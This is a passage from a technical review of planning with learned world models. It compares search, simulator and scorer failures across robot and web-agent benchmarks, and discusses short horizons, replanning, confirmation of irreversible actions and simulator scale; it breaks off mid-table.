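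If the episodes were independent, chance alone would produce improvements as large as those from no selector to WISE about 2 percent of the time on each benchmark. The evidence that WISE beats Robometer alone is much weaker. WISE had two more successes in 50 episodes on RoboLab and led by about one standard error on LIBERO. When Yuan and colleagues drew smaller samples from their results, samples of 24 tasks with ten trials each identified the leading selector only 13 percent of the time. WISE also made episodes take about three and a half times as long.

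### Why the results disagree

Yuan et al. and Liu et al. calculated headroom for a single decision, after which the robot continued without a selector. WISE chooses at every decision, so small improvements can add up over an episode. This can't fully explain the different results, because Yuan et al. also tested selectors at every decision and found almost no gain.

The gain probably depends on the strength of the robot model. Cosmos 3 Edge failed in 94 percent of RoboLab episodes, which left far more failures to prevent than Cosmos Policy did in its stronger tasks. Gao and colleagues likewise found their gains where the model often failed. But WISE's results on LIBERO don't follow this pattern. Success rose from 51.6 to 53.6 percent on the group of tasks where DreamZero was weakest, and from 92.6 to 95.8 percent on the group where it was strongest.

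Another likely cause is how much the candidates vary. Yuan and colleagues divided the spread of actions within a decision by the spread across all decisions and got 0.016 for Cosmos Policy and 0.093 for RynnVLA, although the two used different benchmarks. If Cosmos 3 Edge and DreamZero also produce more varied samples than Cosmos Policy, a selector would have more to choose from without deliberate pushes. On RoboLab, every selector beat the single sample, including one that checked only the smoothness and limits of the movement and reached 10 percent. This suggests some of the model's samples were bad and easy to avoid.

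The studies also used different scorers. The negative results for Cosmos Policy mostly concern its own value estimate and general measures of image quality. WISE uses a model built to judge robot progress, and the selector by Gao and colleagues was trained on the results of competing actions at the same decision. Running Robometer on Cosmos Policy's candidates would help separate the effect of the scorer from that of the candidates. A held-out estimate for Cosmos 3 Edge and DreamZero would also help, and it needs only one extra run per candidate.

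## When a plan fails, is the search, the simulator or the scorer at fault?

A plan can fail because the planner never considered a good action, so failure alone doesn't show that the planner exploited an error. Suppose the shopping agent considers only clicking "Office Products", with a predicted score of 0.3, and typing "Disk", with 0.5. It types "Disk" and doesn't find the right drive. "Electronics" would have scored 0.8, so the agent would have clicked it if it had been on the list. Now suppose the list also includes "Electronics" and the misleading "Clearance" link, which scores 0.9. The agent clicks "Clearance" and fails. A longer list wouldn't have helped here, because the agent had already considered a good action.

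Jia and colleagues built a test on this comparison. They take a failed task with a known solution, rate the solution with the planner's own simulator and scorer, and compare the result with the candidates that the planner tried. Their planners use a cost, which works like a score except that lower is better. If *c* is the predicted cost, *ā* the known solution and *C* the set of candidates tried, a search failure is one where

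$$c(\bar a) < \min_{a \in C} c(a)$$

In a search failure, the planner would have scored the solution above everything it tried, but never found it. In a scoring failure, at least one failing candidate scored at least as high as the solution. This comparison comes from machine translation, where researchers score a correct translation with the model to find out whether the model or its search caused a bad output.

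### Results in four environments

The planners search with the cross-entropy method, as V-JEPA 2 does. On PushT and Wall, the search sampled 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds and based each new round on the ten with the lowest predicted cost. The robot then executed the average of the final ten or so, without replanning.

In PushT, the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position, and in Wall, a dot must pass through a door to reach the other side. Metaworld and RoboCasa involve robot arms. For every environment except Wall, Jia and colleagues took a short segment of a recorded demonstration, replayed its actions and used the last image as the goal, so the recorded actions were a known solution. For Wall, they wrote a path through the door. The simulators were DINO-WM, the similar JEPA-WM, and V-JEPA 2.

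| Environment | Simulator | Tasks | Failures | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | DINO-WM | 96 | 34 | 29 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 96 | 28 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 64 | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 112 | 67 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 112 | 85 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 90 | 15 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA 2 | 90 | 10 | 0 |

The RoboCasa result is weaker evidence than the others, because the robot could solve 69 of the 90 tasks by standing still and there were few failures to classify.

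Jia and colleagues confirmed this directly for PushT. On 64 other tasks, they executed 900 of the 9,000 candidates that the planner had considered for each one. The planner failed 20 tasks, and only three of those had a successful candidate among the 900. In the other 17, the known solution had a lower predicted cost than all 900. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* reports a similar result with JEPA-WM. After a full search, the last round contained a successful sequence in 68.8 percent of PushT episodes, and the top-scored sequence succeeded in 66.7 percent, so choosing better in that round could have raised the success rate by only about two percentage points.

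The conclusion about Wall is less certain. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, executed the current plan after every round of the search. With DINO-WM on Wall, 56 percent of plans succeeded after 11 rounds but 39 percent after 30. The planner found a working plan for 122 problems at some point in its search, but its final plan failed on 64 of them. In all 61 cases where they could compare the two plans, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost. On PushT, with the same type of simulator, the final plans still solved all 46 problems that the planner had solved during its search.

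Both findings can apply to the same failure. Suppose the search finds a working plan with a predicted cost of 0.3, then abandons it for a failing plan at 0.2, and the known solution has a predicted cost of 0.1. Jia and colleagues' test classes this as a search failure because the planner never tried the known solution. But the planner also abandoned a working plan because the failing plan's predicted cost was too low. Jia and colleagues recorded only the last round of candidates on Wall, so their data can't show how often this happened. The two planners also had different settings, and theirs succeeded on 61 percent of its tasks.

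Tian and colleagues traced the errors that the search exploited on Wall to the training data, where some recorded positions did not match the pictures. Planning with a simulator trained further on corrected positions succeeded 82 percent of the time. The simulator was therefore responsible for much of the failure on Wall, even though a longer search exposed its errors.

### Separating the simulator from the scorer

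A scoring failure can come from the simulator or the scorer, because a plan's predicted distance to the goal depends on both. To separate them, Jia and colleagues executed the plans and measured the distance to the goal in the same way, but from pictures of the real outcomes. If the scorer works on real outcomes but not on predicted ones, the simulator is at fault.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is, in this case, the chance that a randomly chosen successful plan scores better than a randomly chosen failed one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Metaworld with DINO-WM, AUROC was 0.94 when the scorer used real outcomes and 0.54 when it used predicted ones. The scorer could recognise success, so the fault lay in the simulator's predictions.

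Predicted costs tended to be too low for the planner's choices and too high for the known solutions. The planner's lowest-cost candidates had a median predicted cost of 0.32 and a median real cost of 0.63. The known solutions had a real cost of 0 but a median predicted cost of 0.58. In one task, the simulator predicted that the planner's choice would swing a door open, at a cost of 0.79. The door stopped partway, and the real cost was 1.67. The known solution, which did open the door, had a predicted cost of 1.00.

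*The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* makes a similar comparison by applying one classifier to two sets of a simulator's internal states: those based on real observations and those the simulator predicts. The classifier's AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.71 over 15 predicted steps. Since the classifier doesn't change, the drop must come from the predictions.

Sometimes a scorer chooses only slightly better when it is given real outcomes instead of a simulator's predictions. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* divides the regret of the top-scored candidate by the average regret of a random choice, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than random. On PointMaze, a navigation task, scoring real outcomes instead of JEPA-WM's predictions reduced this ratio from 0.61 to 0.06. On PushT, it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so even a perfect simulator would have done little to help that scorer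 choose better among the final candidates.

This is consistent with the finding that plans on PushT fail mainly because of the search. Regret in that comparison depends on how close each candidate gets to the target, and the candidates came from a smaller search that had made them similar. A scorer can rank near misses poorly and still correctly rate a solution that the search never produced.

### Which remedies work

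When the search was at fault, better starting candidates helped most. Jia and colleagues retrieved demonstration segments in which the robot or pusher started and ended in roughly the right positions, and put 100 of them into the first round of the search. On PushT, successes out of 96 rose from 62 to 80 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 79 with JEPA-WM. On Wall, successes rose from 39 to 59 out of 64. Sampling four times as many candidates instead raised PushT successes to only 70 with each simulator.

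On Metaworld, the same fourfold increase lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks with each simulator. Successes fell from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM but rose from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM, a rise that could be chance. Searching less didn't help either. On 28 practice tasks with DINO-WM, cutting the number of candidates to a tenth reduced successes from 13 to 9, and all the failures were still scoring failures. Even 450 candidates were enough to include one that the simulator overrated.

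Jia and colleagues then tried planning without the simulator by averaging the 30 demonstration segments that best matched the robot's starting position and goal. The table compares this method with other ways of using the same 30 segments, tested on 168 new Metaworld tasks.

| How the action was chosen | Solved with DINO-WM | Solved with JEPA-WM |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest predicted cost | 84 | 87 |
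| Search starting from the 30 stretches | 92 | 89 |
| Closest match, no simulator | 93 | 93 |
| Average of all 30, no simulator | 127 | 127 |
| Lowest cost on real outcomes | 134 | 135 |
| At least one of the 30 works | 159 | 159 |

The last two rows show that good candidates were available in nearly every task and that the scorer would usually have chosen one if the predictions had been right. A planner couldn't use either method, because both require executing every stretch.

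Averaging helps because the stretches scatter around a solution, so their individual errors partly cancel. Suppose each one ends on average 1 centimetre to the right of the target, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. The expected squared error of a single stretch is 1² + 3² = 10. Averaging 30 stretches reduces it to 1² + 3²/30 = 1.3, because averaging shrinks the random error but leaves the shared error of 1 centimetre unchanged.

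Averaging the demonstrations fails when good paths don't average to a good path. On Wall, the demonstrations pass through the door at different times, and their average solved only 3 of 64 tasks. Averaging also depends on knowing where the robot's hand should finish. Without that information, its successes on Metaworld fell from 127 to 13. A small policy trained to imitate the demonstrations also performed well, with 128 successes. The comparison still shows that letting the simulator choose among the demonstrations wasted much of their value.

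A simulator with serious errors can still be useful if the search stays close to familiar actions. On the original 112 Metaworld tasks, every failure of the ordinary search was a scoring failure. Yet starting the search from demonstrations of the same task raised successes from 45 to 88 with DINO-WM and from 27 to 72 with JEPA-WM.

### Making only the simulator worse

The four environments differ in many ways, so comparing them can't prove that simulator errors cause scoring failures. Jia and colleagues therefore went back to PushT and stored the weights of the simulator's predictor with fewer bits, which makes its predictions less precise. They left the tasks, the scorer and the search unchanged.

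The first two result columns show what share of failures on up to 32 practice tasks were scoring failures. The last two show how many of 96 new tasks the planner solved when its search started from demonstrations.

| Bits per weight | Scoring failures, DINO-WM (%) | Scoring failures, JEPA-WM (%) | Solved, DINO-WM | Solved, JEPA-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (original) | 22 | 33 | 86 | 85 |
| 6 | 80 | 0 | 57 | 85 |
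| 5 | 90 | 38 | 44 | 86 |
| 4 | 91 | 73 | 6 | 67 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 |

Degrading the simulator shifted the main cause of the planner's failures from search to scoring. Some of the percentages are based on very few failures, such as three for JEPA-WM at 6 bits, but the change at the lowest precision is clear. Averaging demonstrations doesn't use the simulator, so it solved 53 of the new tasks at every precision. That was clearly worse than searching with the original simulators, but clearly better than searching with the 3-bit versions.

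Moving the goal farther away can have a similar effect. When Jia and colleagues moved the PushT goal from 30 to 60 steps away, scoring failures with DINO-WM rose from 3 of 20 failures to 13 of 25. With JEPA-WM, however, 18 of 19 failures were still search failures. The right fix can therefore depend on the simulator and the goal, even within the same environment.

The test is more useful for explaining failures than for choosing a remedy. Jia and colleagues found that trying both remedies on practice tasks, or comparing their success rates, led to the same choices as the test.

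### When a better simulator wouldn't help

Another way to locate the fault is to replace the learned simulator with exact dynamics. *IMWM* (2026) did this and found that planning barely improved, because the search still missed good actions. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports that planning fails even with perfect predictions if the goal takes more steps to reach than the planner imagines. A scorer that measures only the distance to the final picture can penalise a necessary detour. V-JEPA 2 avoided this problem by using intermediate pictures as goals.

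Jia and colleagues couldn't use Metaworld's standard tasks for their main test because the goal in those tasks is 100 steps away, while the planner simulated only 30. In 44 failures, the first 30 actions of the known solution never scored better than the planner's candidates. This would have looked like a scoring failure even with a perfect simulator.

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a planner that reached 94 percent of goals 25 steps away but 26 percent of those 100 steps away. The paper concludes that closing this gap did not require a better simulator. Of three versions of the simulator, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions gave the planner its best results on distant goals.

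A scorer can also rate the right kind of outcome at the wrong time. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (ICML 2026 workshop), Vesessook and Yang studied planners that imagine a sequence of steps but execute only some of them before replanning. The scorer rated the situation at the end of the imagined sequence, but the robot replanned before following the plan that far.

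Suppose a robot simulates ten steps, executes the first five, and then replans. A plan that wanders for five steps and then goes straight to the target can get the same score as one that approaches steadily. If the robot chooses the wandering plan, it executes only the wandering part, and it may then choose another plan of the same kind. The robot might never arrive even if every prediction is correct, and someone who looked only at the success rate might blame the simulator.

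Vesessook and Yang fixed planning on PushT and on TwoRoom, a navigation task, by scoring the last step to be executed instead of the last step imagined. Adding up the scores along the way substantially improved results on a wider set of tasks. Neither change was enough in a version of TwoRoom with a misleading layout, where the best of their scoring methods succeeded 26.5 percent of the time. Planning through waypoints raised success to between 78.8 and 92.7 percent, although retrieving the nearest recorded example also did well.

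### A test for language-model planners

The web-agent studies by Gu and colleagues and by Chae and colleagues ran only parts of such a test. Gu and colleagues compared the scores of right and wrong actions, but didn't link the comparison to the agent's failed attempts. Chae and colleagues gave GPT-4o the real next pages and found errors in its judgement, but the right action was always among the choices, so their test couldn't reveal search failures.

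*SIMMER* (2026) classifies the failures of language-model plans by when they become apparent. Trying to chop food before picking up the knife fails at once, while other mistakes go unnoticed and may become impossible to correct. The classification helps determine whether replanning could fix the plan, but not whether the search, the simulator or the scorer caused the mistake.

A full test could use a self-hosted website that researchers can reset, and tasks that a person has already completed. The researchers would find the first step where the agent left a path that could still succeed, and save the page, the candidate actions and their predicted scores. They would then run the person's action through the same simulator and scorer. If it scored higher than every candidate, the agent had not proposed a good enough action.

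If the search wasn't at fault, the researchers would execute both the person's action and the agent's choice on copies of the site, then give the scorer descriptions of the real results. In the shopping example, the simulator was at fault if the scorer prefers "Electronics" once it has an accurate description of the towels on the "Clearance" page, and the scorer was at fault if it still prefers "Clearance".

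The test would need some changes for language models. Their predictions and ratings vary from run to run, so each action would need several runs. WebDreamer's three-level ratings would also produce many ties, which researchers should count separately from both kinds of failure. The descriptions of real pages should be as short as the simulator's predictions. Otherwise the scorer might choose better because it had more detail, and researchers would mistakenly blame the simulator for predicting the wrong page.

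## Do short horizons, replanning and real execution limit the damage?

An agent can limit the harm from an overrated action even if nobody knows why the action was overrated. It can plan only a few steps ahead, check the real result before choosing again, and use that result to correct later predictions.

A short horizon leaves fewer plans to compare and fewer steps over which errors can build up. With five possible actions at every step, there are 5 one-step plans and 125 three-step plans. If each plan has a 1 percent chance of a far too favourable prediction, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such plan is 5 percent among 5 plans and 72 percent among 125. Longer predictions are also less reliable. If each predicted step is right 95 percent of the time, three steps in a row are right 86 percent of the time, and ten only 60 percent.

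### How short is short enough?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a simulator exploitable if it reverses the true ranking of two policies. The paper proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large, continuous set of policies, where any policy can be changed slightly, for instance by making one action a little more likely.

Each policy has a true value and a value according to the simulator. If a small change to a policy raises one value and lowers the other, the simulator ranks the original and changed policies in the wrong order. Unless one of the two values is the same for every policy, the simulator avoids such reversals only if, at every policy, the same direction of change raises both values fastest. In that case, it ranks all the policies in their true order.

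The result still holds if the agent considers only policies whose true value is within a small margin of the best. But choosing the wrong policy from a reversed pair then loses at most that margin in true value. To exclude small reversals, the paper adds a tolerance ε and counts a reversal only if the first policy's value is higher by more than ε in reality and the second policy's value is higher by more than ε in the simulator.

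With this tolerance, a short enough horizon is safe. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and a discount factor γ, which makes a reward *t* steps away count γ*ᵗ* times as much as one now. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so a discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10. The simulator's error δ is the share of probability that it assigns to the wrong next states, for the state and action where this share is largest. No reversal larger than ε is possible if the effective horizon is at most

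$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

Suppose the simulator never misplaces more than 1 percent of the probability, and the designer accepts reversals of up to 1 unit of reward. Then δ = 0.01, ε = 1, and

$$H = \frac{2 + \sqrt{0 + 400}}{2} = 11$$

A policy can earn at most 11 units over that horizon, so the tolerance is about 9 percent of the maximum. With δ = 0.04, the safe horizon falls to 6. Extending it to 21 with the same tolerance would require reducing δ to 0.0025.

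The formula comes from a limit on how wrong the simulator can be about any single policy. For an effective horizon *h*, its estimate of the policy's value is off by at most

$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

which is 1 in the example. To reverse a pair by more than ε in both directions, the simulator's errors on the two policies would have to add up to more than 2ε. That is impossible if each error is at most ε.

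The limit can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit per step while it stays in a safe state. One action always keeps it there, and the other has a 1 percent chance each time of ending all future rewards. Over 11 steps, always choosing the first action earns 11 units, and always choosing the second earns about 10 on average. A simulator that swaps the two actions has an error of only 0.01, but it reverses these values.

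Most simulators will do better than this worst case. In one of the paper's small examples, with a horizon of 10 and an error of 0.14, the formula allows reversals of up to 5.58 units, yet the simulator orders all the compared policies correctly. A simulator with a larger error can also be less exploitable. In two other examples, the largest reversal is 4.35 units when the error is 0.64, but only 0.66 units when the error is 0.81.

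The formula is hard to apply to a web agent because δ depends on the worst prediction for any action on any page. If the simulator gets the page behind a single button completely wrong, δ is 1 and the safe horizon is 1 + ε. An effective horizon of 1 is always safe in this theory, but only because it counts just the reward for the current action, which doesn't depend on the simulator. WebDreamer worked best with a horizon of one step, but its scorer rates the predicted next page, so a single false prediction can make the score wrong.

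### When the goal lies beyond the horizon

A short horizon can also make a planner worse. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* tests this on sixteen Metaworld tasks with a simulated robot arm, using a simulator built on the encoder V-JEPA 2.1. The planner is given an image of the completed task as its goal, much as in V-JEPA 2. A scripted expert needs 16 to 53 steps to finish these tasks. The table gives success rates over 320 attempts per setting.

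| Steps imagined | No real observations after the first (%) | Replanning from a real observation at every step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 | 30 |
| 30, same computation as 5 | not reported | 47 |
| 30, six times the computation | 36 | 52 |

Extending the horizon from five imagined steps to thirty helped more than replanning, even though errors had six times as many steps to build up. Replanning also helped more at the longer horizon, adding about 8 points with five steps and 16 points with thirty.

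The planner needs the longer horizon because its score measures only the distance to the goal. If the goal is twenty steps away and the planner imagines five, good and bad plans end at similar distances from it, and a necessary detour can even seem to lead away from it. One test compared the expert's next actions with 100 random sequences. When the robot had to close a drawer and the target was twenty steps ahead, about 75 of the random sequences scored better than the expert's with five imagined steps, and none did with twenty.

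Planning only a few steps ahead can rank actions badly even when the simulator is exact. When the planner imagined five steps with the exact simulator, its success rate fell from 92 to 41 percent as the target moved from five to twenty steps away. With the learned simulator, it succeeded 40 percent of the time at twenty steps. A predictor 81 times larger made better predictions but didn't extend the distance at which the planner could rank actions reliably by imagining five steps.

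Prediction errors probably do more harm at longer horizons. On eight tasks with targets twenty steps away, extending the planning horizon from five to twenty steps raised success from 17 to 37 percent with the learned simulator and from 4 to 55 percent with the exact one. The two planners measured distance differently, so prediction errors may explain only part of the difference.

Random sequences are also easy to beat. With twenty imagined steps, about a quarter of slightly altered copies of the expert's actions scored better than the original. The cross-entropy method compares mostly similar plans in its later rounds, so a long prediction can be good enough to reject bad plans and still let the search exploit small errors among the remaining ones.

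Nearby goals avoid this conflict. A planner that imagined five steps and replanned after each one succeeded in 76 percent of attempts when its goals were pictures of the situation five steps ahead. The pictures came from an expert's run of the same episode, which a robot facing a new task wouldn't have.

With the same help, the simulator could also improve a vision-language-action model. Choosing among eight of the model's proposals raised success from 65 to 77 percent, and none of the sixteen tasks got worse. On the seven tasks with the most room for improvement, the learned simulator produced 82 percent of the gain that an exact simulator did, and success stopped improving after sixteen candidates. On four tasks with new objects or movements, success rose only from 2.5 to 6 percent, because the model rarely proposed anything that would work.

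### Replanning corrects the state, not the simulator

When an agent replans, it starts from the real situation instead of the one it imagined. In the shopping example, the agent clicks "Clearance", finds towels instead of hard disks, and can go back to the front page, so the mistake adds two clicks.

But if nothing else has changed, the simulator will again predict half-price disks, and "Clearance" will again score 0.9. The agent can go back and forth between the two pages until it reaches its step limit. To escape the loop, it has to remember what the link led to and use that in its next prediction or choice.

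A planner also has to decide how often to replan. World action models usually produce a block of movements and execute a fixed number of them before replanning. Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethink Before You Execute* that the right time to replan depends on how the execution is going. Their system estimates progress from the current camera image, the remaining actions and the execution history, and replans when the robot stops advancing. On real robots, it ran the model 26.9 percent less often on easy tasks without lowering the success rate, and raised the success rate by 13.3 points on difficult ones.

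*When to Trust Imagination* (2026) adds a small verifier that checks, while the robot moves, whether the real camera image still fits the predicted images, the planned actions and the instruction. If it doesn't, the robot abandons the remaining planned actions and replans. Across six tasks on a real robot, this improved average success by 13.33 percent compared with always executing 64 actions, and added 2.33 seconds per task. A check like this could catch some exploited errors, because an action chosen for an impossible outcome will soon produce images that don't match the prediction.

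Robots may not need to observe their surroundings constantly if their goals are close. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, a planner given pictures of nearby goals succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on variants of familiar tasks when it went up to ten steps without a new observation. It failed when it went 25 steps between observations.

### Replanning on generated pictures

Some systems replan after every step without observing the world. *WorldGuide* (Deria, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates videos of long procedures, such as cooking or folding paper, from a picture and a goal. A planner selects the next action, the video generator produces a clip of it, and the planner processes the clip before it selects another action or marks the task complete.

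Deria and colleagues tested the system on 980 procedures and used a language model to judge whether each finished video showed the goal being achieved. They compared the system with a version that fixed its actions in advance and another whose planner received a list of the actions it had requested but not the clips.

| Version | Videos that achieve the goal (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of actions | 11.71 |
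| Replanning from the list of past actions | 14.72 |
| Replanning from the generated clips | 33.33 |
| Correct actions supplied | 38.82 |

Looking at the clips helps because the generator often fails to follow the planner's prompt. If the prompt specifies chopped onions and the clip ends with a whole onion, the planner can prompt the generator again. This makes the video more consistent, which is the system's purpose.

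A generated clip is a prediction of what will happen when an agent acts in a real kitchen. If the clip shows rice cooking in ten seconds, the planner will move on to the next step, and replanning from the video will treat the rice as cooked when it would really be raw. A camera over the stove would reveal the mistake, but another generated clip probably wouldn't.

The robot planner in the first results column of the Metaworld table also replanned at every step from its own predicted state, and it did better when it received real observations.

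The plans in *WorldGuide* also looked much better than their results. A second language model judged that 91.75 percent of the action sequences would achieve the goal if carried out correctly, but only a third of the videos showed the goal achieved. The planner covered 80 percent of the required actions when it was given recordings of correctly performed steps, and 64 percent when it was given the system's own clips. Deria and colleagues note that a bad clip can mislead the next decision, so errors can spread through the rest of the procedure.

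### Correcting predictions with real results

Real execution can correct the simulator as well as the agent's view of its situation. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Calibrated Optimization*, apply this to a language model that improves other agents. In each round, the language model edits the program around a fixed model, such as its memory or tools, then runs the new version on training tasks.

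The method adds a written world model, a document of claims about how the agent will respond to edits. Each claim comes with a confidence level, the conditions where it applies, and the evidence for and against it. Before every run, the optimizer writes down which tasks the edit should help and why. Afterwards it compares this prediction with the results and revises the claims that were wrong.

In one case, the agent was losing track of evidence in long histories of its own actions. The optimizer predicted that answering from a short summary would improve success on the affected tasks by at least 10 points. The change fixed five tasks but broke four others, because the summary step ran every time and replaced correct answers. In the next round, the optimizer used the summary only when the agent had no proper answer. Five more tasks passed and no task that had passed before failed, which raised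 the training success rate from 45 to 57.5 percent.

Chen and colleagues compared the method with the same optimizer without the document, and both versions could read all earlier results. The table gives the improvement over the original program, in percentage points, on the training tasks and on held-out tasks. LongMemEval and LoCoMo test memory for long conversations, GAIA tests research with tools, AppWorld tests the use of simulated everyday apps, and Terminal-Bench tests command-line work.

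| Benchmark | Training, no document | Training, document | Held-out, no document | Held-out, document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | 43.0 | 55.0 | 38.5 | 46.0 |
| LoCoMo | 12.4 | 18.7 | 8.0 | 15.8 |
| GAIA | 2.5 | 17.5 | 6.0 | 21.2 |
| AppWorld | 20.0 | 33.3 | 7.2 | 10.2 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.5 | 10.0 | −0.7 | 1.5 |

The document led to better programs on every benchmark, but it didn't remove the optimizer's curse. On AppWorld, an apparent gain of 33 points shrank to 10 on held-out tasks, even though the training scores came from real runs. Each method had only one run on each benchmark, and the figures for the two memory benchmarks are the best of three held-out results.

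The predictions remained weak. Chen and colleagues removed the results of the edit in question from the final document, gave it to a fresh model, and asked which types of task the edit would help or harm. When the model predicted harm, it was right 22 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent without the document and 18 percent with a copy that contained false claims. This ranking held in all four runs they examined, but four runs are too few to rule out chance.

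Keeping notes may not be enough without checking predictions. In a smaller test on LongMemEval, an optimizer that could write free-form notes averaged 42.7 percent on the training tasks, about the same as one without notes (43.0 percent). The full method, which includes checking predictions, averaged 46.7 percent. Each average comes from three short runs whose results overlapped, so this is only weak evidence that checking helps.

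The optimizer's lessons can also go out of date. When Chen and colleagues replaced the model inside the finished AppWorld program, the new model wrote longer notes, and the program sent all of them back at every turn. At the highest reasoning setting, it ran out of space on 99 of 372 tasks. The method assumes that the environment responds the same way throughout a run, which is risky for a live website.

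Real results correct overestimates more readily than underestimates. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action keeps choosing overrated ones, so it sees their real results and can lower its estimates. It rarely tries underrated actions and may never learn that they were good. Real feedback is therefore well suited to reducing exploitation of the simulator's errors, as long as the agent can recognise the same error when it recurs. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses this feedback in a simulator of AI research, which predicts the outcomes of proposed experiments. The system runs a few of the top-rated proposals and adds their results to the records that the simulator reads.

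### Actions that can't be undone

A corrected prediction comes too late for the purchase that revealed the error. Replanning also gives the agent more opportunities to make such an error. Suppose again that one candidate in a hundred triggers a glitch and gets the highest score, and that the agent compares 16 new candidates at each of ten decisions. The chance that it executes at least one glitch is

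$$1 - 0.99^{16 \times 10} \approx 0.80$$

On average, the agent executes about 1.5 actions per task that were chosen because of a simulator glitch. It will usually still finish if each one only wastes a click, but if each one places an order or causes a collision, only one task in five ends without damage. Comparing four candidates instead of 16 lowers the chance of at least one glitch per task to 33 percent. Lowering that chance to 5 percent with 16 candidates would require a simulator that produces a glitch for only about one candidate in 3,100.

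A simulator is also hardest to correct on irreversible actions, because the agent can't safely try them to find out what they do.

An agent can use the simulator as a final check. In *From Word to World* (2025), agents shop in WebShop, a simulated online store where checking out ends the task. Before checking out, the agent uses a language model to simulate the outcome. It checks out only if the simulator predicts success, and otherwise keeps shopping. This raised the success rate of every agent tested, and allowing between two and ten simulator checks generally gave the best results.

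*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* distinguishes such a check on a single action from the more common practice of ranking several candidates. A single check gives the agent less opportunity to exploit the simulator, because the agent doesn't search for the action with the most favourable prediction. Repeated checks restore some of that opportunity. If the simulator wrongly approves 5 percent of bad purchases and the agent keeps proposing different bad ones, the simulator has a 10 percent chance of approving at least one within two checks and a 40 percent chance within ten.

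A stronger check collects real evidence before the agent acts. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) presents BLACKSWAN, which applies to any action that would change something. The agent predicts the intended effect, lists specific ways the action could be wrong, and tests each one using what it has already seen or actions that only read information. It executes the action only if the tests rule out every suspected problem. On difficult AppWorld tasks, this raised the success rate over the strongest alternative by 14.9 percentage points with the model's thinking mode on and 25.2 points with it off.

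In the hard-disk example, the agent might suspect that the basket contains the wrong product or that the order will go to an old address. It can check both by opening the basket and the address page, without changing anything. It then doesn't have to rely on the simulator for facts that the website can supply. But the agent will miss problems it doesn't think to check for, and some consequences, such as whether the seller will ship the disk, don't appear on any page.

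The agent can also ask the user to confirm irreversible actions. If only one of its ten actions is irreversible, it needs to ask once per task. With 16 candidates, the chance of a glitch at that step is about 15 percent, and a user who notices nine errors in ten would reduce the chance of an unnoticed glitch to 1.5 percent. The request has to show the real checkout page with the product, price and address, because a summary of the predicted outcome could repeat the simulator's mistake and make a bad order look fine.

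The agent shouldn't rely on the simulator to decide when to ask for confirmation either, because the simulator can make a destructive action, such as deleting a file, look harmless. A fixed list of actions that require confirmation, such as paying, deleting and sending, doesn't depend on the simulator's predictions, but it will miss unusual buttons that have the same effect.

Human confirmation is less practical for robots because almost any movement can cause a collision, and a person can't approve every one. The robot needs a safeguard based on real measurements, such as a sensor that stops the arm near an obstacle. Comparing the camera image with the predicted image can also help, but a mismatch appears only after the arm has started to move, so the robot has to move slowly enough to stop in time.

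## Do larger simulators leave fewer errors to exploit?

Asking the user to confirm a purchase limits the harm from a simulator error but doesn't correct the simulator. A larger simulator might not make the error. Larger models usually predict better on average, but a planner acts on the candidate with the highest score, which may be one the simulator has overrated. The question is therefore whether large errors in a candidate's favour become rarer as simulators grow, and whether they do so faster than planners add candidates.

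### Four kinds of scale

Developers can give a simulator more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), pretrain it on more general data, such as web text or internet video, or train it on more action data, which record a situation, an action and what followed. They can also leave the simulator unchanged and let the planner use more computation at decision time, for instance to compare more candidates.

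General data can't fully replace action data. Cooking videos show many people lifting pans by the handle, but hardly any robots trying to lift one by the rim. *Autonomous Video Generation for Self-Evolving World Models* (2026) uses the term "causal gap" for the difference between predicting what tends to happen in recorded data and predicting what a specific action by a specific robot will do. In WebDreamer's tests, a 7B simulator trained on recorded web interactions did slightly better than a 72B model without that training.

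More computation at decision time gives a planner more chances to find an error, but it often helps. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, widening the search with the same simulator and scorer raised success on PushT from 12.5 to 67.4 percent when the agent planned only once. The best way to use the computation depends on the task. On PointMaze, replanning with small searches succeeded 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 77.1 percent for one large search that took more computation.

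### What would count as a real reduction

If a larger simulator leaves fewer errors to exploit, the gap between the chosen candidate's predicted score and its true value should shrink when the number of candidates is held fixed. The planner should also be able to consider more candidates before adding more makes its choices worse. Comparing simulators at equal computing time would be misleading, because a slower simulator evaluates fewer candidates and may be exploited less for that reason alone. Regret, the difference in true value between the best candidate and the chosen one, should also be measured, because halving every predicted score can narrow the gap without changing the planner's choice.

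In the earlier glitch example, 1 in 100 candidates had a predicted score of 10 but a true value of −1. Suppose a larger simulator cuts that rate to 1 in 1,000. The table gives the average true value of the planner's choice and how far its predicted score exceeds that value.

| Candidates | True value, 1 in 100 | Overrated by | True value, 1 in 1,000 | Overrated by |
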